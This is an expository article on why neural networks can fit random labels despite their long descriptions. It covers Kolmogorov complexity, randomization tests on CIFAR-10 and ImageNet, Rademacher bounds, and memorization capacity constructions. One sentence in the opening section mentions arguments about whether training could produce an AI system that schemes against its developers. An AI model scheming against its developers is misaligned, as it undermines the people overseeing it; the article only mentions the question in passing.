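# Why neural networks easily learn functions with long descriptions: random labels, lookup tables and smooth functions

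## Description length, fitting and generalizing

Neural networks easily learn some functions that take many bits to write down, and they fail on some that fit in one line of code. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of 50,000 small photographs a label picked at random from ten classes, then trained an ordinary image network on them. The trained network gave the assigned label for every photograph. No rule connects such labels to the pictures, so the only way to specify them is to list them. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on a much shorter rule called parity, which adds up the bits at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the sum is odd. With strings of about 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing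 after a reasonable training time, although it was large enough to compute the rule.

These two results are hard to reconcile with the popular view that neural networks work because training favors simple functions, meaning those that a short program can compute. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) defends a version of this view, arguing that real-world data mostly has short descriptions and that neural networks are biased toward short descriptions too. Some arguments outside learning theory also depend on the assumption that training favors short programs, including some about whether training would produce an AI system that schemes against its developers. If the assumption is false, or true only in a weaker form, those arguments need other support.

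### Measuring a description in bits

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Kolmogorov usually gets the credit, for a paper of 1965, though *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that Solomonoff (1964) and Chaitin (1966) described the idea independently. In symbols,

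K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where x is the object written as a string of bits, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the interpreter that runs it. A string of 50,000 zeros has a very low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A string with no pattern has a complexity close to its own length, because the best program for it is little more than the string with a print instruction in front.

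Changing the programming language changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves this with the trick behind self-extracting archives. Suppose an interpreter for language B, written in language A, is v bits long. Putting it in front of any B program gives a program that runs in A. The complexity of a string x in A is therefore at most its complexity in B plus v, and v is the same for every x. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a list of 166,000 bits, but it is far longer than a 30-bit rule, so a claim that one tiny rule is "simpler" than another means little unless the language is specified.

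Shen also proves that no algorithm computes K. Any compression program gives an upper bound on K, since the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program for the original. But a failure to compress shows only that this compressor found no pattern.

For labeled data, the useful measure is K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that receives the inputs x and outputs the labels y. The photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues take up about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed (50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in three colors, at eight bits each), but none of those bits count toward K(y|x). A classifier likewise receives the picture and has to supply only the label. Parity has a short description by this measure however many examples it labels, because the program needs only a loop and one bit per input position to mark whether the parity includes that position.

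### Why random labels need the full list

Suppose each label is a coin flip and there are n of them, so that 2^n label strings are possible. Now count the programs shorter than n − c bits. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^c of the 2^n label strings have a program that saves more than c bits. With c = 20, that is less than one string in a million. This argument only counts programs, so it holds even though K is uncomputable, and it doesn't require searching the strings for hidden patterns.

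Giving a program the pictures does not help it describe random labels, because the experimenter fixes the pictures before drawing the labels, and each program still outputs at most one list of labels for those pictures. Blier and Ollivier (2018) prove the result for programs that are given the pictures, with any number of classes, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The proof does not depend on how the program works, so it also covers programs that contain a neural network.

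The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. A label chosen at random from ten classes carries log2(10), or about 3.32 bits, so random labels for the whole training set carry about 166,000 bits. There are 10^50,000 possible lists of labels, or about 2^166,096, but fewer than 2^166,000 programs shorter than 166,000 bits. Since each program produces at most one list, programs that short can produce fewer than one in 2^96 of the lists.

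The proof covers only labels from a truly random source. Software usually makes "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a short seed, so a label list made that way has a short description. Ordinary learning methods can't pick up any pattern in a good generator's output, so the two kinds of labels are practically the same for training a network. But the difference matters in an argument that relies on exact Kolmogorov complexity.

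The true CIFAR-10 labels can be described in far fewer bits than random labels. Blier and Ollivier measured their description length by imagining a sender and a receiver who both have the pictures. The sender transmits the first few labels in full. Both sides then train the same network on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, so a label takes few bits when the network gives it a high probability. They retrain the network as more labels arrive. The whole set took 45,300 bits, about 27% of the full list, and this is an upper bound. The saving comes entirely from the relation between pictures and labels, which random labels lack.

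### What training changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The small version of the Inception architecture that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 of them. The network multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this in each layer until it produces ten probabilities, one per class. The loss measures how badly those probabilities match the labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which describes how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The experimenters draw random labels once and keep them for every epoch,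 so each pass pushes the network toward the same answers.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Blier and Ollivier point out that the sum of these terms, with logarithms to base 2, is also the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the pictures and the trained network. This is the full 166,000 bits if the network gives every class a probability of one tenth, and almost zero if it fits the labels with near certainty.

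Where did the bits go? Goldblum and colleagues give an inequality that answers this. Write L for the total loss in bits and K(p) for the complexity of the trained network. Then

K(y|x) ≤ L + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + a constant.

For random labels the left side is about 166,000 bits. If training has brought L close to zero, K(p) must account for nearly all of this, since the logarithmic term contributes only about 35 bits. So a network that has fitted random CIFAR-10 labels takes roughly 166,000 bits or more to describe. Training cannot have found a short program for the labels, because none exists. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) describes the same tradeoff throughout training. On random labels, each unit of reduction in the loss requires a unit of added complexity in the model. On ordinary data, the early reductions require much less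 added complexity, since simple models already classify the easy examples.

### Three things "learning" can mean

Zhang and colleagues write that networks easily fit random labels. Blier and Ollivier, discussing the same finding, write that no learning has occurred. Goldblum and colleagues prove a theorem under which learning from random labels is impossible. They agree about the facts, but "learning" can mean any of three separate achievements, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between these meanings.

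One is representation, which means that some setting of the weights gives the right output on every training example. The setting only has to exist, whether or not any procedure would find it. Zhang and colleagues define representation this way, for a finite sample and any assignment of outputs.

Saying that a network can fit a function by training is a stronger claim, because training has to reach such a setting of the weights from its usual starting point. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018), the researchers chose weights by hand so that a network computed parity exactly, added random noise to those weights, and trained from there. The error went to zero when the noise was small, but with more noise the network did not learn parity, even though a perfect setting existed.

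Generalizing means giving the right output on inputs that were not in the training set. When labels are random, the label of a new picture has no connection to the labels already drawn, so a network can represent and fit the training labels but cannot generalize from them. The Inception network that scored 100% on its randomly labeled training pictures scored 9.78% on the test pictures, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that what makes optimization easy must differ from what makes networks generalize.

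Goldblum and colleagues prove that on random labels no classifier of bounded complexity can do appreciably better than guessing, *even on the training data*, once the data set is large enough. This is consistent with the results above because CIFAR-10 is far too small for the theorem to rule out fitting random labels with a network the size of Inception. At 32 bits per weight, the Inception network has room for about 53 million bits, more than 300 times what the labels require.

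A network can fit its training examples without generalizing to new ones. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on parity over a hidden half of 18 input bits. The optimizer was AdamW, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. With 2,400 training examples and 10,000 steps, the network got 99.3% of the training examples right but only 53.7% of the test examples, where chance is 50%, so it had fitted the data without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it got 50.6% even on the training data, so it had not fitted the data either. With 100,000 steps on data sets of that size, it reached 100% on both training and test examples. Whether Transformers can learn 18-bit parity therefore depends on the data, the training time and whether "learn" means fitting or generalizing.

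### Length against difficulty

Description length and training difficulty are separate properties of a task, and every combination occurs. In the grid below, "easy" means only that training fits the examples.

| | Easy to train | Hard to train |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | The label copies the first input bit | Parity over an unknown subset of 30 bits |
| **Long description** | 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10 | More random data than the network can store |

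The copying rule needs one large weight on one input. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured overfull networks like the one in the last cell. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained language models on random strings and found that the amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however many strings they added.

Description length alone does not determine how hard a function is to train, since parity has a short description but is hard to learn, while the CIFAR-10 labels have a long one and are easy to fit. The tasks in the two cells on the right are hard for different reasons. An overfull network has too little capacity, whereas the parity network could compute parity perfectly with the right weights, but training does not find them. A task can also change cells as its size changes. Paren found that a plain multilayer network with 8,000 training examples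 reliably learned parity on strings of up to 16 bits, although the program for 16 bits is hardly any shorter than the program for 30.

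## Experiments in which networks fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues used a randomization test, a method from statistics in which researchers destroy the relationship under study and then repeat the same analysis. Contrary to their expectations, training did not stall or even slow down badly once the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Their paper came out in 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2017. The test has since become a standard tool for checking theories of generalization.

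### The randomization tests

Zhang and colleagues altered either the labels or the pictures. In one version they replaced every label with a random class. In another they replaced each label with a random class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. They altered the pictures in three ways: they shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same order, shuffled each picture differently, or replaced the pictures with pure noise that had the same mean and variance as the originals.

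They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels, including the step size and how quickly it shrinks. A fit that needed special tuning would have been weaker evidence about ordinary training. They did turn off regularization, the additions to training that limit how closely a network fits its examples. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percent accuracy. The last column shows the same networks trained on true labels, also without regularization.

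| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 10.12 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

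Inception and AlexNet are designed for images, while the plain networks have no built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. This difference greatly affects test accuracy when the networks are trained on true labels. But all five networks fit nearly all the random labels, so memorizing does not require an architecture suited to images.

Networks can also fit random labels on the much larger ImageNet dataset. It has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes, so a random labeling takes about 12.8 million bits to describe. With no change of settings, a full-size Inception network got 95.20% of these labels right. Its accuracy on the test pictures was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

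Training took longer with random labels than with true ones, by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. The loss stayed high for the first passes through the data, then dropped quickly. Networks began to fit noise pictures sooner than randomly labeled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because noise pictures lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

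When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error climbed steadily toward 90% as the fraction of random labels, p, approached 1. Such a network learns whatever real pattern remains and memorizes the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues also prove by construction that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labels for n examples of d numbers each, but the proof doesn't show that training would find those weights.

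### Runs that did not reach a full fit

AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each step. With the same weight decay, it still reached 100% training accuracy on true labels. Inception and the plain networks fitted the random labels even with weight decay on. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%. Combining weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 91.18%.

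Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared several regularizers by plotting how well a network fitted random labels against its accuracy on held-out real data. Dropout worked best. At suitable strengths, it considerably reduced the fit to random labels and left accuracy on real data almost unchanged. This shows that regularization can slow memorization within a fixed training time, but not that it makes memorization impossible.

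Other incomplete fits had causes other than regularization. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input in sequence, did not fit random labels perfectly, although a plain network and an image network in the same experiments showed similar behavior overall. The word "easily" therefore applies to common image networks with light regularization, and the ease of fitting varies with the architecture and settings.

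### Why Rademacher bounds became uninformative

Learning theory already had a measure of the ability to fit random labels, called Rademacher complexity. It applies to a whole class of functions H, such as everything that one network can compute under any setting of its weights. Take n inputs and flip a coin for each, writing σ_i = +1 or −1 for the result. Then find the function in H whose outputs h(x_i) agree best with the coins, and average its score over all possible coin flips:

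R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

If every output is +1 or −1, a class with a single function scores 0, because that function agrees with a fair coin half the time on average. A class that can match any sequence of coin flips scores 1. A class whose best function usually matches 75% of the flips scores 0.5.

This number matters because it limits the error on new inputs. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard bound for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

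error on new inputs ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If R(H) is 0.05 and a function in the class fits the training set perfectly, its error is guaranteed to be below 7%, which is a useful bound. If R(H) is 1, the bound rises to 102%, which every classifier satisfies.

Zhang and colleagues infer that R(H) is close to 1 for the networks they trained. Training finds one setting of the weights, and the best setting must fit the labels at least as well, so each successful fit raises the estimate. Their runs had ten classes, but they expect the same result with two. H does not depend on the training labels, so the bound is the same for the Inception network that misclassifies 14% of test pictures and the one that misclassifies 90%. The theorem is still correct, but it cannot explain why the first network generalizes.

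One possible fix is to shrink H, for instance by limiting the total size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the known restrictions of this kind explain the results. Their example uses linear models fitted to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of the fitted weights rose from about 220 to 390. If small weights explained good generalization, the model with the lower test error should have had smaller weights. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of a training procedure changes when one example changes, has the same weakness as Rademacher complexity because it also ignores the labels.

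### Patterns first, then noise

A better theory must take the data into account, because the same network and training procedure produce both outcomes. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences during training. If a network stored every example separately, all examples should be about equally hard. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and many others incorrectly almost every time. On noise pictures, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With random labels on real pictures, the differences were somewhat larger than chance would produce, a sign that the pictures still share features.

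Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned function was. For each picture, they searched for a change too small for a person to see that would switch the predicted class. The share of pictures with such a change grew during training on every data set, and it was higher for networks trained on noise. When some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels and its function became more complicated. They conclude that networks learn simple patterns first. "Simple" here means that few boundaries between classes pass close to the data, which can be true of a function that has no short program.

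*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the two phases in plain networks. After five epochs, the networks gave the original, correct class for 96.3% of the corrupted examples when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and still did so for 82.8% when 80% were corrupted. They gave the corrupted label for at most 3% of these examples. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the networks gave the corrupted label for 96% to 98% of the corrupted examples.

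So a network passes through a stage in which it classifies a mislabeled picture of a cat as a cat, although every training step on that picture pushes it toward the wrong label. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, saw the same stage in deeper image networks trained with half the labels shuffled. The later memorization occurred abruptly in the last layers, which regrouped the pictures by their assigned labels, while the early layers went on grouping them by true class to the end of training. Resetting late layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored much of the lost test accuracy.

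### What the early layers learn when every label is random

Training on entirely random labels still changes a network's early layers in a regular way, even though the labels carry no information about the inputs' true classes. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that the first layer learns the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. For photographs, these are directions in the space of small pixel patches.

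They prove it for inputs from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with starting weights distributed equally in all directions. Random labels don't depend on direction either. Any rotation or reflection that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged therefore also leaves the distribution of trained weights unchanged, so the trained weights vary along the same principal directions as the data. The proof does not determine how strongly they vary along each one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are not Gaussian, the alignment held approximately. The spread of the weights along a principal direction first rose and then fell as the spread of the data along that direction increased.

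This alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then switched to 25,000 other pictures. The network learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were true or random. Larger weights could have explained this, since they alter the effective step size, but the advantage remained when the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the switch. In a small network, they then replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones that had the same covariance, which describes the filters' principal directions and the spread along each. The new filters gave nearly all of the same gain, so the network had carried over a summary of the pictures rather than the memorized labels.

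Under other settings, the first round of training made the second one slower. Units in the later layers had become so specialized that many stopped responding once the labels changed, and widening the layers reduced this effect. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, the inner weight matrices have low rank after training on true labels, meaning they act mainly along a few directions. Their rank is much higher after training on random labels.

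### Random labels with data augmentation

The random-label experiments described so far left out data augmentation, a standard part of training image networks. Augmentation alters each picture anew at every pass, by cropping, flipping or recoloring it, but keeps its label. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks with augmentation and found that a network can memorize random labels and learn useful features at the same time.

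Their network had two parts: a large encoder that turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a small final part that turned those numbers into a label. After training the network on random CIFAR-10 labels, they tested the encoder alone. For each test picture, they found the 20 training pictures with the most similar encodings and took a vote among the *true* labels of those pictures, which had not been used in training. Accuracy was 76.2% when the network was trained with augmentation and 12.4% without it, compared with 40.6% for an untrained encoder. Training on true labels with augmentation gave 91.3%. The full network trained on random labels with augmentation still produced the assigned label for every original training picture, and the memorization was located in the final part.

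It was slow. For about 3,000 epochs neither the loss nor the quality of the encoder improved, and then both improved rapidly.

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain the result by saying that the network lacks the capacity to memorize thousands of altered copies of each picture. To test this, they gave every copy its own random label. As the number of copies grew, the network could no longer fit the labels within 980,000 training steps. When copies of one picture share a label, the network can avoid memorizing each copy by encoding them alike, which requires features that cropping and recoloring don't change. Such features also help to tell cats from trucks. A control showed that a shared label alone was not enough to produce features this useful. When they replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 pictures with 50 different pictures of the same true class, the encoder scored 12.4%, compared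 with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 pictures.

Augmentation multiplies the examples but lengthens the shortest description of their labels only slightly. A program needs to store the 166,000 bits that specify CIFAR-10's random labels only once, plus a way of recognizing which picture a copy came from. The trained network likewise splits the task into recognizing the original picture and recalling its label. Here training did find a more compact solution than storing every copy separately, but only after a long delay and when separate storage had become infeasible.

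### Twenty networks with the same labels

A list of labels does not determine what a network does with a picture that is not on the list. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, examined this by training 60 networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set, 20 in each of three conditions. The first group trained on the true pictures and labels, the second on the true pictures with one fixed set of random labels, and the third on data in which independent random pixels replaced each picture. Within a group, the networks differed only in their starting weights. Each network had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, followed by a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

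They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy (uncertainty) of the average of the 20 predicted distributions over the ten classes, minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. It is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, and largest when each network is certain and their choices are spread evenly over the classes.

With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test pictures. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while as they memorized, then agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On test pictures, their confidence and disagreement both kept growing. For random pixels, disagreement on new inputs closely followed the level expected from 20 equally confident networks whose top classes were independent. For random labels on photographs, it stayed somewhat below that level. Attri and Guth also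 report, without showing the data, that the class predicted for a test photograph is uniformly distributed across starting weights. If so, a shared preference for certain classes can't explain the lower disagreement, and something else must, such as differences in confidence between networks.

The 20 networks disagree on new pictures, which counts against the idea that memorizing networks give each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, by a measure of similarity common to all networks. Each network could still be using its own measure. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion, that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes related work by Morcos and colleagues, in which the deep layers of generalizing networks resembled one another much more than those of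 memorizing networks. The random labels fix the outputs only on the 50,000 training pictures, and the starting weights determine much of what a network outputs on other pictures.

### How memorization changes with the size of the data set

Attri and Guth then varied the width of the network and the number of examples. They used eight widths, five training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 pictures, the three conditions and two training policies, for a total of 240 runs. Each run ended when the network had fitted every training example or after 100 epochs. The boundary between fitting and failing, which they call the capacity frontier, was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

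Networks of many widths fitted the true labels. For random labels, the required width grew roughly as n^0.4 with a fixed batch size and step size, where n is the number of training examples. Because the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, the weights needed grew as about n^0.8, a little more slowly than the number of labels. Random pixels were the most demanding, with the required width growing roughly as n^0.5 to n^0.7. These are the widths needed to fit the data within 100 epochs, and longer training might change them.

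The more surprising result concerns time. In one epoch a network sees each example once, so the number of epochs is also the number of presentations per example. For one fairly wide network, Attri and Guth recorded the epoch t95 at which training accuracy first reached 95%. A simple formula described the measurements:

t95(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training examples. Under the fixed policy, b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. The limiting value a was about 10.3 presentations for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The table works out the formula for the smallest and largest training sets, taking b as 75,000.

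| Condition | a | Presentations at n = 3,125 | Presentations at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

With random labels, the number of presentations needed per example fell by more than a third as the number of examples, n, grew, so training on some examples must speed up the memorization of others whose labels are unrelated. If the network filled in a table of independent entries, the number of presentations per entry would not depend on n, and if the entries competed for space, it would rise with n. A drop is expected with true labels, since each new example of a cat helps the network learn the others, but random labels offer no such help.

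Multiplying the formula by n suggests how this could happen. The total number of presentations is an + b, so each example adds a to the total, and b is a fixed number of about 75,000. With 108 examples in a batch, b presentations amount to about 700 updates of the weights. A small training set needs 24 epochs to supply 700 updates, and the full set needs one and a half. On this reading, training first brings the network into a state where it can memorize at all, and every example benefits from that preparation. After that, each example needs about the same number of presentations whatever the size of the set. The network can't be storing examples as independent entries throughout training, but storage could still be close to independent once the preparation is over. The alignment found by Maennel and colleagues probably isn't all of the preparation, because b was just as large for random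 pixels, which should have no preferred directions to align with.

Attri and Guth do not claim to know the mechanism. In their second policy, they raised the batch size and step size in proportion to the amount of data, which kept the number of updates per epoch about constant. The drop persisted for true and random labels. For random pixels, it disappeared on the larger datasets, where the network did not finish memorizing within 100 epochs and training was sometimes unstable.

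Arpit and colleagues had earlier found the opposite trend, with the number of epochs needed to fit noise pictures rising with the size of the training set. They used a plain two-layer network and waited for 100% accuracy, which makes the last few hard examples count for more. Competition for space may also outweigh the shared preparation when a network is closer to its limit. Neither group tested these explanations, so the falling curve is better treated as a result from one setting than as a general law of memorization. All the networks in the 2026 study were small and convolutional, all the data came from CIFAR-10 or had its format, and each point on the curves came from a single run. Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a compact description of their measurements. Still, one clear case in which the number of presentations falls is enough to show that networks don't have to memorize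 entry by entry.

### Random labels on top of ordinary training

Networks trained on random labels are an extreme case, and they don't show how much an ordinary network retains about single examples. Becker and colleagues measured this by training an image Transformer on the true ImageNet labels while also giving each image one of 100,000 random labels. An extra output layer, called a random-label prediction head, learned to predict the random label from the features that the network computes just before its ordinary output. The head's errors were used to update only the head, so the rest of the network trained as usual.

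By the end of training, the head got about 70% of the random labels right, where guessing would get one in 100,000. Heads attached to earlier layers did worse, and one attached after the first layer had an accuracy close to zero. As a control, the researchers froze the network at various epochs and trained a new head from scratch. The head failed on an untrained network, so training on the true labels had made it possible for a head to predict the random ones.

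Becker and colleagues take this as evidence that the network memorizes much of its training set, and they use the head's accuracy as a practical proxy for Rademacher complexity. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network toward less extreme probabilities, all lowered this accuracy. But the rest of the network receives no information about the random labels, so only the head can store them. The head's 70% accuracy shows that the features keep individual pictures far enough apart for a single layer to attach arbitrary labels to them. This is a weaker kind of memorization than Zhang and colleagues observed, though it appears in a network that generalizes.

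Becker and colleagues removed this picture-specific information by adding a penalty that favored features on which the head failed. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but it fell on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer pictures, and the benefit disappeared on small subsets of ImageNet. They suggest that when a class has few examples, the features those examples share may be coincidental, in which case a new picture is better classified by its resemblance to a single remembered picture.

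## How many arbitrary labels a network can store

A network that fits 166,000 bits of random labels has to hold those bits in its weights, so its size limits how many labels it can fit. Suppose it has p weights and the computer uses b bits for each. The weights then have 2^(pb) possible settings, and each setting produces one list of labels for a given set of n inputs. With two classes there are 2^n possible lists, so a network can produce all of them only if

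pb ≥ n.

With C classes the condition is pb ≥ n log2 C. It holds for every architecture and every training method.

Storing random CIFAR-10 labels takes at least about 5,200 32-bit weights. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had more than 1.2 million. A real network can't use every bit, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Mathematical results on how close a network can get to the minimum with the best possible weights differ greatly from measurements of how close it gets through training.

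### Two random labels per weight

In 1965, Cover proved one of the earliest capacity results, for a single threshold unit. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Morris and colleagues credit Cover and later researchers with finding that a single-layer network can store up to two bits per weight.

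The proof counts labelings. Think of the inputs as points in a space of d dimensions and of the weights as a plane through the origin. The label of a point depends on which side of the plane it lies. Let L(n, d) be the number of labelings of n points that some plane produces, assuming the points have no special alignment. Now add one more point. Every labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a plane that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so there are L(n, d−1) such labelings, and

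L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1).

A single point has two labelings. Starting from there, the rule gives

L(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ],

where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n−1.

A single unit with d weights can produce all 2^n labelings of n points in general position when n is at most d, and exactly half of them when n is 2d. When d is large, the fraction drops sharply around n = 2d. With 100 weights, a unit can produce more than 99.99% of the labelings of 150 points, half of those of 200 points, and fewer than 0.1% of those of 250 points.

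The same unit therefore has a capacity of 100 labels if it must fit *every* labeling, and about 200 if it only has to fit a typical random one. The theorems about deeper networks use the stricter requirement, while experiments with random labels test the looser one.

### One weight per label

Adding a second layer removes the unit's restriction to labelings that a plane can produce. Zhang and colleagues' theorem that 2n + d weights are then enough for any labels has a proof simple enough to carry out by hand. Their hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network computes

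f(x) = w1 max(a·x − b1, 0) + w2 max(a·x − b2, 0) + … + wn max(a·x − bn, 0).

All n hidden units share the same d input weights, a. Each unit has its own threshold b and output weight w, so the network has d + 2n parameters.

We first choose a so that the projection a·x is different for every example. Almost any a works, because two examples have the same projection only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. We then sort the examples by projection in increasing order and put one threshold just below each projection. The first example activates only the first hidden unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. Requiring the right output on every example gives n equations for the n output weights. The first equation contains only w1, the second only w1 and w2, and each later equation adds one new weight with a positive coefficient. We can therefore solve the equations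 in order, whatever the labels are.

Take three examples with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

0.5 w1 = 1

1.5 w1 + 0.5 w2 = 0

2.5 w1 + 1.5 w2 + 0.5 w3 = 1.

The first equation gives w1 = 2. Putting this into the second gives 3 + 0.5 w2 = 0, so w2 = −6. The third becomes 5 − 9 + 0.5 w3 = 1, so w3 = 10.

This network fits its three labels exactly, but its output swings widely between them, rising to 2 at projection 1.5 and falling to −2 at 2.5. Beyond 3, the output climbs without limit. If the labels go on alternating, the next output weights are −14, 18 and −22, and the output's swings keep growing. With 50,000 alternating labels, the last weight would be close to 200,000 in size.

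For CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the construction needs 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. The input weights and thresholds depend only on the pictures, so the 50,000 output weights hold all the information about the labels. These output weights are not a table of independent entries, because changing the first label changes w1, which forces changes in the weights after it.

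Zhang and colleagues also give a deeper version. They split the line of projections into intervals, use one layer for each interval, and add a few units that select the correct layer's output. This makes the layers narrower, but the total number of weights still grows in proportion to n.

### Many labels in one weight

A label from ten classes carries 3.3 bits and a weight usually has 16 or 32, so using one weight per label seems wasteful. Deep networks can use fewer weights, but not for all inputs. Sontag proved in 1997 that for the usual kinds of hidden unit, no network with far fewer weights than examples can fit arbitrary labels on every set of inputs. Later proofs that use fewer weights require the inputs to be a minimum distance apart.

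Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, proved that about n^(2/3) weights are enough to memorize n labels if the largest distance between two inputs is less than Δ times the smallest. A large Δ adds few weights, since their number grows only with the logarithm of Δ. For ImageNet, log2 Δ is below 17. By their calculation, 0.7 million weights can memorize the classes of a million ImageNet pictures, and 4.5 million can memorize the classes of 15.8 million objects in the Open Images collection, which has 600 classes. By the counting limit, each weight must then store at least 14 bits in the first case and slightly more than 32 in the second, which is more than an ordinary 32-bit number can hold.

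*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduced the number of weights needed to store n arbitrary labels to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its network is 12 units wide but very deep, and works in three stages.

1. It projects each input to a number on a line, scaled so that any two examples are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives every example its own whole number, which serves as its address.
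2. The examples, in order along the line, form about √n groups of about √n each. For each group, the designer writes the addresses one after another in binary to make one very long number, and does the same with the labels. Both numbers go into the weights. Given an input, the network produces the two numbers for its group.
3. The network reads the addresses out of the first long number one at a time and compares each with the address of the input. When they match, it outputs the label at the same place in the second number.

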